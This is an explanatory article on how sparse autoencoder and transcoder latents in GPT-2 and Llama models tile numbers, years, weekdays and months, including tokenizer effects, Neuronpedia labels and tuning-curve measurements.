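# Range-tuned sparse autoencoder latents for numbers, years and calendar dates

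## What a range-tuned latent is and how models read numbers and years

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each word it reads, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few parts, called latents, from a stock of thousands. Many latents have a meaning that a person can state in a phrase, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Ordered quantities (integers, years, calendar dates) are often divided among a set of range-tuned latents, which each fire on one stretch of values and together cover the whole range. For example, one latent fires on years from the early 1960s to about 1970, and another fires on the years after that. Such sets appear in several open language models. Researchers don't yet know whether the breaks between neighbouring latents come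 from the model itself, the autoencoder, the software that splits numbers into pieces before the model reads them, or the model's training text.

### Activations and the dictionaries that rewrite them

Most language models are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention sublayer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, and both add their output to the token's vector. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token between layers.

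Individually, these numbers seldom have one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that the model has more things to represent than neurons, so it represents each one as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. If only a few directions are in use on any one token, a second network may be able to find the directions.

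Write x for the activation vector on one token. The encoder half of a sparse autoencoder computes one number for each latent i:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, and the product wᵢ · x measures how far x points that way. The bias bᵢ sets how large the product must be before the latent fires. The result zᵢ is the latent's activation, which is zero for most latents on most tokens. The decoder half then rebuilds the vector:

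x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here n is the number of latents, c is a constant offset, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, a vector of length one that the latent adds in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy training trades for sparseness. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. Bricken and colleagues also subtract the offset from x before encoding, which only changes the value of bᵢ. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Some later designs, known as top-k, drop the penalty and keep only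 the k largest activations on each token.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, leave this machinery alone and change its target. A transcoder takes the input x of an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output. With ŷ for the sum that the decoder produces, the loss becomes

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both dictionaries, trained sets of directions that rewrite activations as a sum of a few active parts. A sparse autoencoder latent has encoder and decoder directions that belong to the same set of activations, whereas a transcoder latent has an encoder direction that reads a layer's input and a decoder direction that writes part of that layer's output. A transcoder latent that fires on the 1960s therefore marks something the layer does when it processes those years, and its decoder direction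 need not resemble how the 1960s are represented in the input.

### Lines, circles and helices

Changing only the year in a sentence moves the model's activation vector. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran 199 years through one sentence template in Llama 3.1 8B and did the same with ages, temperatures and days of the week. The resulting activations lay along thin curves in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Such a low-dimensional curve or surface is called a manifold, though Bhalla and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

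Three shapes recur in work on numbers and dates.

- On a **line**, the vector moves in one direction at a steady rate: x = p + tv, where t is the quantity, p a starting point and v a direction. Bhalla and colleagues list age and temperature as lines.
- On a **circle**, it comes back to where it started: x = p + r cos θ u + r sin θ v, with radius r, angle θ and two perpendicular directions u and v. Days of the week behave like this, with Sunday next to Monday.
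- A **helix** is a circle with a line added: x = p + r cos θ u + r sin θ v + αθ s. The vector goes round in the plane of u and v while it climbs along a third direction s, and α sets the climb per turn. Years have roughly this shape, because they repeat (every decade has a year ending in 7) and also advance.

One number specifies a position on the line, the circle or the helix. But the line occupies one dimension of the activation space, the circle two and the helix three, and this affects how many latents a dictionary needs.

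Models seem to need several cycles at once to represent whole numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fed the integers from 0 to 360 to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found strong cycles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the activations near the bottom of the network. From 0 to 99, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) increased almost linearly with the number. Their "generalized helix" expresses the activation for an integer a as a fixed matrix applied to nine functions: a itself, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

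To test the helix, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. They found similar evidence of a helix in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But the helix probably doesn't fully describe how the models represent numbers. On three of six tasks, including integer division, it did worse than a generic fit using principal components. Over the longer range, the first principal component also jumps at 100, even though GPT-J has a single token for each number on both sides.

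### Range-tuned latents and what resembles them

A tuning curve plots a latent's activation against the value of a quantity, such as the year. The term comes from neuroscience, where it describes cells that respond to edges at certain angles or to places in a room. A range-tuned latent has a tuning curve that is high on one connected stretch of values and near zero elsewhere. Several such latents form a tiling if each fires on a limited part of a manifold and together they cover it. A boundary is a value at which the strongest-firing latent in a tiling changes.

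A dictionary can also represent a manifold without dividing it up. In capture, a small fixed set S of latents fires on every value, and those latents alone rebuild every point to within some small error ε. With the constant offset set aside, the condition is

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold, summing over the latents i in S

Bhalla and colleagues allow S no more latents than the manifold has directions, so at most one for a line through the origin, two for a circle and three for a helix. Two latents with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ could represent a circle of radius 1, with the offset cancelling the ones. The position on the circle then determines how strongly each latent fires, whereas in a tiling it mainly determines which latent fires. In dilution, the mixed case, many overlapping and partly redundant latents share one manifold, and no small group accounts for it. Bhalla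 and colleagues use "tiling" more broadly, to include dilution, and call the clean division into separate pieces "shattering". Which outcome training favours depends on the loss, which can be calculated by hand for a circle.

The encoder formula limits where range tuning can occur. Along a straight line x = p + tv, wᵢ · x + bᵢ is linear in t, so it crosses zero at most once. If years lie in order along such a line, a latent with the plain encoder can fire above some year or below some year, but it cannot fire on the 1960s without also firing on the 1950s or the 1970s.

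A latent can be tuned to a range if the manifold is curved. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and a latent's encoder direction points at Wednesday, the latent's activation is max(0, cos φ − b), where φ is the angle from Wednesday and −b is the bias. Tuesday and Thursday are a seventh of a turn away, where the cosine is 0.62. With b = 0.7 the latent fires only on Wednesday, and with b = 0.5 it fires from Tuesday to Thursday. The circle is the same in both cases, so the width of a tuning curve depends partly on the dictionary. Top-k dictionaries can produce ranges even on a straight line, because other latents that activate more strongly on either side of the range keep a latent out of the top k there.

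Four other kinds of latent are easy to confuse with a range-tuned one.

- A latent for **one value** fires on 1967 and on no other year. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from a sparse autoencoder and 50 from a transcoder, and judged that 16 of the first and 6 of the second fired on a single token whatever the context.
- A latent for **a digit in a given position** fires on every year ending in 7, say. Bhalla and colleagues found latents for the last digit of the year in most of their dictionaries.
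- A latent for **any number or date** fires on all of them.
- A **threshold** latent fires on everything above a certain value. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, saw threshold behaviour of this kind in the combined output of whole MLP layers, which is weaker evidence that any single latent has it.

The usual way of labelling latents mixes these up, as an invented example shows. Researchers often run a dictionary over a large body of text, list the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, and label the latent by what those passages have in common. Suppose the text contains at least three passages for each year from 1950 to 1989, and five latents respond only to the year.

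| Latent | Kind | 1957 | 1964 | 1967 | 1977 | 1989 | Fires on | Three strongest passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | range-tuned | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1963 to 1971 | 1967, 1967, 1967 |
| B | one value | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1967 | 1967, 1967, 1967 |
| C | last digit 7 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1957, 1967, 1977, 1987 | 1967, 1967, 1967 |
| D | any number or date | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | all forty years | 1967, 1967, 1967 |
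| E | threshold | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 10 | 1965 to 1989 | 1989, 1989, 1989 |

Someone using only the last column would label the first four latents "the year 1967", which is correct only for B, and would label E "the year 1989". A longer list helps only if it extends beyond the passages about the peak year, and a large body of text may contain thousands of those.

Real latents show the same gap between strong and weak firing. Bricken and colleagues studied one that responds to Arabic script, which made up 98% of the tokens where the latent's activation was above 5 but 25% where it was barely active. Looking only at the strongest examples would make the latent seem more specific to Arabic script than it was. Dunefsky and colleagues call this method an imperfect but reasonable proxy, and they used it to count single-token latents, so the 22 they found could include latents like A, C or D.

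The full tuning curve tells all five apart, and it also locates boundaries. Latent A loses two units of activation for each year away from 1967. If a neighbour had the same triangular curve with its peak at 1975, the two would cross at 1971, and that would be the boundary. (The comparison assumes decoder directions of equal length. Where lengths differ, one has to multiply each activation by the length first, or the boundary depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.)

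Even a full curve covers only the values tested. A latent for the tens digit 6 fires on exactly 1960 to 1969 in this window, so it looks like a decade latent until someone tests it on the 1860s or the number 64. Latent E could be range-tuned with an upper limit in 2005.

### How tokenizers cut numbers

A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines whether the model receives a year as one token or as a string of digits. In *TokSuite*, a comparison of fourteen tokenizers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain that each token has an entry in a fixed vocabulary and that the model looks up a starting vector for that entry. The model does not receive the digits inside a token separately. If "1987" is one token, its starting vector need not resemble those of "1986" or "1997" unless training makes them similar.

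GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) uses byte-pair encoding, with no special treatment of digits beyond separating them from letters. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts from single characters, turns the most frequent pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. As a result, common numbers get their own tokens, while rare ones are split into several. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), which surveys how GPT-2 tokenizes the first 10,000 integers, reports that every integer up to 521 has its own token, as does every year from 1930 to 2020. Other integers are split inconsistently. For example, 2249 becomes "2" and "249", 2250 becomes "22" and "50", and 2251 becomes "225" and "1". The tokenizer splits less common years in two, so Hanna and colleagues could treat a year such as 1732 as "17" and "32", but they had to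 exclude 1700 because it is a single token.

Llama 3 follows a stricter rule. The splitting pattern in PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer*, a published implementation, takes one to three digits at a time. *Number Cookbook* (2024) adds that the tokenizer works from the left and leaves any shorter remainder as the last token. That splits 1987 into "198" and "7", provided that "198" is in the vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that some tokenizers group digits in threes and then break up any group that has no vocabulary entry. In Llama 3.1 8B, "198" is in the vocabulary, since Kantamneni and Tegmark report a single token for every integer from 0 to 999.

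Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B split numbers into single digits. Altıntaş and colleagues report this for Gemma 2, and Singh and Strouse confirmed it for Mistral's 2023 model by inspecting its tokens. However, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports one token for the number 9 in Gemma and two in Mistral, whose tokenizer adds a separate token for a leading space before the digits.

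| Model | Rule for digits | "1987" on its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned from frequency | 1987 |
| Llama 3 | groups of up to three, from the left | 198 · 7 |
| Gemma 2 | one at a time | 1 · 9 · 8 · 7 |
| Mistral 7B | one at a time, after a space token | (space) · 1 · 9 · 8 · 7 |

Where the tokenizer splits a number affects how well models do arithmetic. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5, which also groups digits in threes from the left, on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, and it got 75.6% right. Writing the numbers with commas forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right, and accuracy rose to 97.8%. Without commas, accuracy fell to about 8% when the sum had more digits than either number being added. In the wrong answers of the expected length, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth, where the second token begins, was always wrong.

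The tokenizer also determines where to measure a tuning curve. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a model has the complete year only on its last token. Llama 3 splits 1987 into "198" and "7". On "198" it cannot yet distinguish 1981 from 1989, and because this first token changes every decade, the tokenizer could create a boundary between decades in a latent's tuning. On "7", attention has to bring in the rest of the year, and a latent that fires there once every ten years may be responding only to the token "7". In Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, a latent for the 1980s has to combine information from several digits. In GPT-2, 1987 is a single token, so such a latent has to group ten separate vocabulary entries whose spelling the model never receives.

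## Inspecting calendar latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes

In 2024 a group of researchers published the first detailed catalogue of calendar latents on the Alignment Forum. They studied GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers (numbered from 0) and 768 activations per token between layers. Their sparse autoencoders all reconstruct the vectors that enter layer 8, and range in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Because the model, layer and tokenizer are the same throughout, if one dictionary has a single latent for the 1970s and another has ten, the difference must come from the dictionaries.

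*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) describes eight dictionaries of this kind, each twice the size of the one before. The largest has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but the average number active per token rises only from 35 to 44. The paper classifies the latents in a larger dictionary by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions to those in a smaller one (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). It calls a latent "novel" if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is at most 0.7. The rest are "reconstruction" latents, which resemble one already in the smaller dictionary, often because a broad latent has split into narrower ones.

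When Bussmann and Leask added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the smallest one, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered its error. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised it because the dictionary then represented the same content twice. The other 281 lowered it, so a narrow latent can resemble a broad one and still add information. For example, a Tuesday latent might add information to a dictionary that has only a general weekday latent.

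To decide what a latent responds to, the calendar researchers collected the 20 examples that activated it most strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. A latent counted as a Tuesday latent if that token was "Tuesday" in all 20. The check also works for most modern years, which are single tokens in GPT-2, but it would not work in Llama 3, which splits them into multiple tokens.

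This check uses only the strongest examples, so it can misclassify a range-tuned latent as a single-year latent. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, shows that a 2016 latent in the 49,152-latent dictionary fires on 0.038% of tokens in a sample of about 3.1 million. That is about 1,200 tokens, so the 20 strongest examples cover less than 2% of the times it fires.

### Weekdays and months

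The smallest dictionary has one weekday latent, which fires strongly on all seven days. The largest has ten, of which seven fire on a single day each and three fire on every day.

The researchers compared these latents with principal component analysis (PCA). If d̄ is the average decoder direction in the set, latent i gets the coordinates

aᵢ = (dᵢ − d̄) · u₁ and bᵢ = (dᵢ − d̄) · u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the first two principal components of the set. They computed u₁ and u₂ from the single-day latents, then placed the weekday latents from all the dictionaries on one plot. The single-day latents formed clusters across dictionary sizes. The one weekday latent in the smallest dictionary landed near the average of all the others, as one would expect of a latent that adds the same direction whichever day it is.

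Capturing a circle takes two latents, so the smallest dictionary's weekday latent cannot do it alone. The largest dictionary seems to tile the circle with latents that each cover a single day rather than a range of days. A commenter on the post by Bussmann and Leask expected one weekday latent to split first into three, which would span the plane of the circle in varying mixtures, and then into seven that rarely fire together. The first and last stages match the catalogue, except that three general latents remain in the largest dictionary. The researchers do not report the middle stage, and they did not measure how often the single-day latents fire together.

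"All seven days" seems too narrow a description of the general latent, judging by how often the latents fire. Neuronpedia lists what is probably the same latent, labeled "dates and days of the week", as firing on 1.472% of tokens, and its apparent counterpart in the 1,536-latent dictionary as firing on 0.710%. For the 49,152-latent dictionary, Neuronpedia gives 0.021% for a Tuesday latent and 0.023% for a Friday latent. Seven latents at that rate would fire on about 0.15% of tokens, a tenth of the figure for the general latent. Unless the single-day latents miss most mentions of their days, the general latent also fires on a good deal of other text, probably weakly.

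As with weekdays, the smallest dictionary had one latent for months, while the larger dictionaries had many specific ones of roughly equal importance.

### Years

The researchers next looked for latents for single years between 1900 and 2020 and ran the same analysis, which mostly failed. The plot separated a few latents for 21st-century years and none for 20th-century years. A group of single-year latents from one of the smaller dictionaries sat in the middle of the plot, which suggests that the two components capture little of how those latents differ.

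A chart of the years from 1950 to 2020 showed why years are harder. Most latents fired on ranges of years or followed another pattern, such as the starts and ends of decades. Only the largest dictionaries had more than a few single-year latents. Not all multi-year latents are range-tuned, since one that fires on 1960, 1970 and 1980 skips the years in between. The chart also cuts off any range that starts before 1950.

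Weekdays, months and years may differ mainly in how far their latents have split. A dictionary needs only seven latents to give each weekday its own, but 71 to do the same for the years on the chart. If so, larger dictionaries partly replace latents for ranges of years with latents for single years, and the width of the ranges depends on the dictionary's size. GPT-2's own representation of years could still influence where one range ends and the next begins. Changing a dictionary's size also changes its latents for subjects other than the calendar. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) dispute that a dictionary can recover a unique and complete list of basic features.

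Adding the multi-year latents to the analysis gave a much clearer plot. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the latents with their three strongest tokens, and the labels ran counter-clockwise in chronological order. They do not explain the improvement. PCA finds the directions along which a set varies most, and a set of single-year latents contains few from the 20th century. The multi-year latents probably filled that gap, so that the main difference within the set became the period each latent responds to.

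The curve in this plot is weak evidence that GPT-2 itself places years on a circle. Suppose that two latents have similar decoder directions if their periods are close, and that the similarity fades to nothing as the periods move apart. Let t run from 0 for the earliest period to 1 for the latest. The first coordinate then follows roughly cos πt, which separates early from late, and the second follows roughly cos 2πt, which separates the middle from both ends. Since

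cos 2πt = 2 cos² πt − 1

the points lie on a parabola. PCA will draw an arc for almost any ordered family whose similarity fades in this way, so the plot supports the order of the latents more than it supports a particular shape.

The researchers then converted each latent's two coordinates into an angle and a distance from the centre. The angle increased with the year. The distance seemed to reflect how specific a latent was in time. Latents for single recent years were farthest out, those for groups of years were in the middle, and those unrelated to years were closest in. Averaging points on a circle would produce this pattern. On a circle of radius 1, the average of all points within w radians of a given direction lies sin w / w from the centre, and this distance shrinks as w grows. A latent for a decade should therefore be closer in than a latent for one year.

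Latents covered narrower ranges of years for recent dates and wider ranges for earlier ones. The tokenizer cannot explain this pattern within 1930–2020, because every year in that period has its own token. How often each year appears in the training text might explain it. If web pages mention 2015 more often than 1955, a latent for 2015 lowers the training loss on more tokens than a latent for 1955.

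### People and events on the timeline

The researchers also plotted the other latents of the 49,152-latent dictionary, which do not respond to years, and found that many had an angle matching their period. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. The direction behind this ordering is neither a latent in the dictionary nor a principal component of all its decoder directions, so nobody would find it by reading through latents one at a time.

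It is hard to judge how reliable the ordering is. The plot shows only 0.5% of the latents, about 250, presumably those that point most strongly into the plane of the year latents. The researchers labelled a random selection of those that a person could assign to a period, which they acknowledge is a degree of cherry-picking. They do not report a correlation between angle and date. Some placements are also historically wrong, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same time and "knight" much earlier. The researchers suggest that Google's counts of how often books used each word over time may help explain this. If so, the angle partly reflects when people wrote about something, which for Obama and Trump is nearly the same as when it happened.

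They also tried to find the year latents without using labels. They compressed the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and clustered the result with HDBSCAN. One cluster corresponded to the single-year latents, and its principal components looked much like those of the hand-selected set. This shows that the year latents form a group in the dictionary itself, and that the group doesn't result from the choice of which latents to plot. Other researchers have found year clusters by cosine similarity.

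The method did not recover weekdays or months, although manual inspection had given clean results for both. This may be partly because a complete set of single-day latents has only seven members, and clustering algorithms often ignore very small groups. Most of the other clusters had principal components with no clear meaning. The researchers say they spent little time refining the method, so its failure on weekdays is weak evidence about how GPT-2 represents them.

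### Labels in public browsers

Anyone can look at individual latents from these dictionaries on Neuronpedia. It has pages for the set that jbloom released for GPT-2's layer 8 in *Feature Splitting SAEs*, and for a second family that covers every layer with 24,576 latents per layer. A typical page shows one or two short labels, which language models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini wrote from examples. It also lists the ten tokens whose scores as the next token rise most when the latent fires.

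A latent can promote different tokens from the ones that make it fire. The Tuesday and Friday latents both promote "morning", "afternoon" and "night", words that often follow the name of a day. At layer 0, however, the promoted tokens are a good guide to what a latent fires on. The vectors entering that layer are token embeddings plus information about position, and GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to score the next token.

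| Latent | Layer | Machine-written labels | Promoted tokens include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 21677 | 0 | "specific years from the 1990s" | every year from 1985 to 1992 |
| Neuronpedia 9325 | 0 | "references to specific decades, particularly the 1960s" | 1880 and 1920, 1930, 1940 and so on to 1990 |
| Neuronpedia 455 | 1 | "years from the 1990s"; "mentions of the year 1990" | census |
| Neuronpedia 3339 | 2 | "years in the 1800s"; "historical years significant to postal history and reform" | 1860 to 1863, 1865, and round years from 1830 to 1890 |
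| Neuronpedia 1052 | 7 | "years from the 1950s" | 1945, 1946, 1958, Truman, Eisenhower |

Latent 21677 is the most convincing range-tuned latent in the table, but its label gives the wrong range, since only three of the eight listed years are in the 1990s. The scores peak at 2.65 for 1989 and 2.60 for 1990, then fall to 2.29 for 1985 and 2.05 for 1992. The lowest listed score is 1.98, so no unlisted year can score higher than that, but the page does not show whether 1984 and 1993 score just below it or near zero. The latent is at layer 0, so neighbouring years must already have similar vectors before any layer processes them.

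Latent 9325 responds to round years rather than a range in the 1960s, despite its label, and closely matches the decade pattern in the 2024 catalogue. A latent at layer 9 promotes almost the same years, according to Neuronpedia, but fires on 0.258% of tokens, nearly eight times as many as latent 9325. It may respond to phrases that lead up to a decade, such as "in the late", which would fit one of its labels.

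The latent for "years from the 1950s" seems to belong to a family. Neuronpedia reports that a latent at layer 1 promotes ten years between 1946 and 1958. The label for a latent at layer 5 includes 1949, 1950, 1951 and 1953, and Neuronpedia lists "Eisenhower" among the tokens that latent promotes. All three latents suppress the word fragments "hed", "tro" and "resso", so their decoder directions are probably similar. Their shared period looks more like the years after the Second World War than a calendar decade. If a tuning curve confirmed this, the family would be a counterexample to the idea that ranges simply follow the digits.

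When two models labelled the same latent, they often disagreed. For latent 455, the promoted word "census" supports the single-year label, because the United States held a census in 1990. Neuronpedia shows another latent that one model described as specific years and the other as the word "year". Some labels do not describe a range, such as "years from the 1600s and 1800s", which Neuronpedia gives for a latent at layer 1. Others are vague. On Neuronpedia, one model described a latent at layer 8 as years in which events occurred, and the other added "particularly those in the 1980s". Labels like these are not reliable evidence of where a latent's range begins or ends.

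### Parts of a month or a year

Several models have latents for a single month. Neuronpedia describes one in Gemma 2 2B for December and Christmas, and shows one in Llama 3 8B that promotes "December" and "Christmas". The Llama latent suppresses the month names from April to September, which are roughly opposite December in the year. This fits a circular arrangement of months, though it concerns only the model's output.

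The label "dates in December" can also be wrong. Both models gave such a label to a latent in GPT-2, but Neuronpedia lists "isions", "ibel", "oded" and "ipher" among the tokens it promotes. These complete "decisions", "decibel", "decoded" and "decipher", so the latent probably fires on the token "Dec" whether or not a date follows.

Nobody appears to have documented a latent that fires on several neighbouring months, such as a season, or on one part of a month. One of the nearest candidates is a GPT-2 latent on Neuronpedia, but it responds to the words "early" and "late" next to months or years, not to a fixed part of the calendar.

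Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report a latent for day numbers inside dates in Llama 3.2 1B. They trained one dictionary on activations from several layers, choosing for each token the layer that mattered most to the model's next prediction. Their three printed examples for this latent are dates on the 24th, 5th and 15th of a month, with activations of 21.1, 20.6 and 20.3. The similar values for early, middle and late days suggest that the latent responds to any day of the month. GPT-4o sorted this latent and 99 others into types and scored how consistent their examples were. In a check on 100 latents, its scores matched those of human annotators 91% of the time. But the annotators and GPT-4o used the same instructions, which cover only examples of activation, so their agreement does not test for weak responses.

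Other day latents in GPT-2 promote an irregular mixture of numbers. Neuronpedia lists 11, 12, 17, 22, 24, 26 and 29 for one of them. For another, it lists 01, 04 to 09, 27 and 29, so that latent may respond partly to two-digit formatting. For a third, it lists most of the numbers from 2 to 10, plus 13 and 14.

The best candidate for a mid-month latent is in the 24,576-latent dictionary, where it is labeled only "dates in a specific format". Neuronpedia gives it promotion scores of 1.49 for 15, 1.18 for 16, 1.07 for 14, 1.05 for 17 and 0.91 for 13, as expected of a latent for the middle of the month. However, 153 and 155 score about as high as 13, so the latent may have more to do with numbers beginning with 15 than with dates. The scores also measure only which numbers the latent makes more likely to come next, and its Neuronpedia page has no examples of text that activates it. Measuring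 its activation on sentences that differ only in the day, from 1 to 31, would show whether it is range-tuned.

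## Measuring tuning curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran prompt sweeps on Llama 3.1 8B and plotted tuning curves for calendar years. A prompt sweep puts every value of a quantity into the same sentence and records each latent's activation, however weak, whereas the GPT-2 catalogue relied on the strongest examples.

### Prompts and dictionaries

All activations come from layer 19 of the model's 32. For each prompt the researchers kept only the vector on the last token, which varies more in some templates than in others.

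| Quantity | Prompts | Sentence | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 199 | "The date is [year]" | the year's final digit |
| Ages | 99 | "They are [age] years old." | the full stop |
| Temperatures | 150 | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | "outside" |
| Weekdays | 420 | "It's [time] on [day]" | the day's name |

In the year prompts, the last token differs from one year to the next because Llama 3 splits 1987 into "198" and "7". In the age and temperature prompts, the last token is always the same, so any difference between two activations must come from the number earlier in the sentence, through attention. The weekday prompts vary both the day and the time, with enough prompts for 60 times on each day.

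The researchers trained dictionaries of five designs on these layer-19 activations. The designs are TopK, the standard design with its penalty on activity, and three variations on these two.

- In a **JumpReLU** dictionary, each latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold that training sets separately for that latent.
- **BatchTopK** applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others.
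- **Matryoshka** dictionaries work like BatchTopK but arrange the latents in nested groups, and the smaller groups must also rebuild the activations without the rest.

Each dictionary has 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the length of the activation vector. The researchers aimed for 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token in every design except the standard one. The training data were 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. For the main analysis, they kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations held back from training, which left 16 of the 25 they list. A dictionary can meet this threshold and still reconstruct the differences between years badly, since few tokens in ordinary text are years.

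### From a sweep to a tuning curve

For years, the procedure has five steps.

1. Put each of the 199 years into the template.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the layer-19 vector on the last token. Call it x(t) for year t.
3. Pass x(t) through a dictionary's encoder to get an activation zᵢ(t) for every latent i.
4. Choose a few latents that respond. Most never do. A TopK dictionary that allows 64 active latents per token can use at most 12,736 different ones on 199 prompts.
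5. Plot zᵢ(t) against t for each chosen latent.

Bhalla and colleagues plot the top ten latents from each dictionary, presumably ranked by the greedy method described below. In most dictionaries, some of the ten respond to the last digit of the year and peak once every ten years. Others carry information about the decade. The curves overlap, so several latents fire on the same year.

A dictionary needs 199 latents to represent 199 years with one latent per year, but only about thirty if it uses ten for the last digit and about twenty for the decade. Each year then activates two latents instead of one. A helix with one turn per decade makes this split possible, because separate latents can reconstruct its circular part and its steady climb. The digit latents may also have a simpler explanation, because the last token of each prompt is the digit itself.

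Only the decade latents are candidates for range tuning, since a latent for years ending in 7 fires on about twenty separate years in the sweep. Bhalla and colleagues describe the tuning curves as smooth and localized, which seems to fit the decade latents better than the digit latents. They do not report where individual decade latents start and stop firing, so it is unclear whether a latent for the 1980s fires only on 1980 to 1989 or also on a few years before or after.

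The plots also cannot show whether the decade latents cover the whole range, because they include only the top ten latents. A complete set of digit latents would fill all ten places, and twenty decades would need more than ten. If no range-tuned latent appears for some period, the dictionary may lack one, or it may rank below the top ten.

Each point on a year curve comes from a single prompt. The measured activation is exact, because the model and the dictionary give the same result each time, but one prompt does not show how much the curve would change in another sentence. A latent that fires on "The date is 1987" might not fire on "a film from 1987", or might fire over a different range of years. The GPT-2 catalogue uses varied text but includes only strong activations. A sweep with several templates, checked against ordinary text, would avoid both problems.

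Tuning curves for ages would be especially useful, because all 99 prompts end in the same full stop, which cannot create a boundary by itself. However, Bhalla and colleagues show curves only for years, hue and sentence length. They describe the hue and sentence-length latents as having mixed selectivity. The sentence-length curves come from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences, which differ in much besides length, so some of that mixed selectivity may reflect what the sentences are about.

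For temperature, there is only a verbal description. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the company where most of the researchers work, mentions a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the range and another for extreme heat that fires at the other. Two threshold latents, one firing below a certain temperature and the other above a certain temperature, would fit this description. Range tuning would require a latent that fires on, say, 50 to 70 degrees but not on lower or higher temperatures.

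### How many latents a manifold needs

Tuning curves show which values a latent responds to, but not how much it helps to rebuild the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues measure this with restricted R², the share of the variation along a manifold that a dictionary can rebuild with only n of its latents.

Let mⱼ be the vector to rebuild for prompt j, and m̄ the average of these vectors. The method chooses latents one at a time by their decoder directions. It starts with a residual rⱼ = mⱼ − m̄ for each prompt and picks the latent i with the largest value of

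Σⱼ (rⱼ · dᵢ)²

which is the amount of remaining variation along dᵢ. It then removes that part from every residual, replacing rⱼ with rⱼ − (rⱼ · dᵢ)dᵢ, and repeats the search until it has n latents. This is a greedy method, since it takes the best latent at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

Next, the researchers encode the prompts in the usual way, set every latent outside the chosen n to zero, and decode. If m̂ⱼ is the result for prompt j, the score is

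R² = 1 − Σⱼ ‖mⱼ − m̂ⱼ‖² / Σⱼ ‖mⱼ − m̄‖²

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on using the average for every prompt.

Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If a dictionary captures the circle, two latents are enough for a score of 1. If it has a separate latent for each day, two latents reconstruct two days perfectly and leave the other five at the origin, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. Each further latent adds 1/7, so a score of 1 requires all seven.

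In Llama, the average score across quantities and dictionaries kept rising as Bhalla and colleagues added latents, and levelled off only when there were many more latents than dimensions in the manifolds. This is good evidence against capture, at least as a general rule. They conclude that the dictionaries are in the mixed regime of dilution.

But the score alone does not distinguish dilution from a clean tiling, which also needs more latents than dimensions, as the weekday example shows. The case for dilution depends on the overlap between tuning curves and a separate analysis of which latents fire together.

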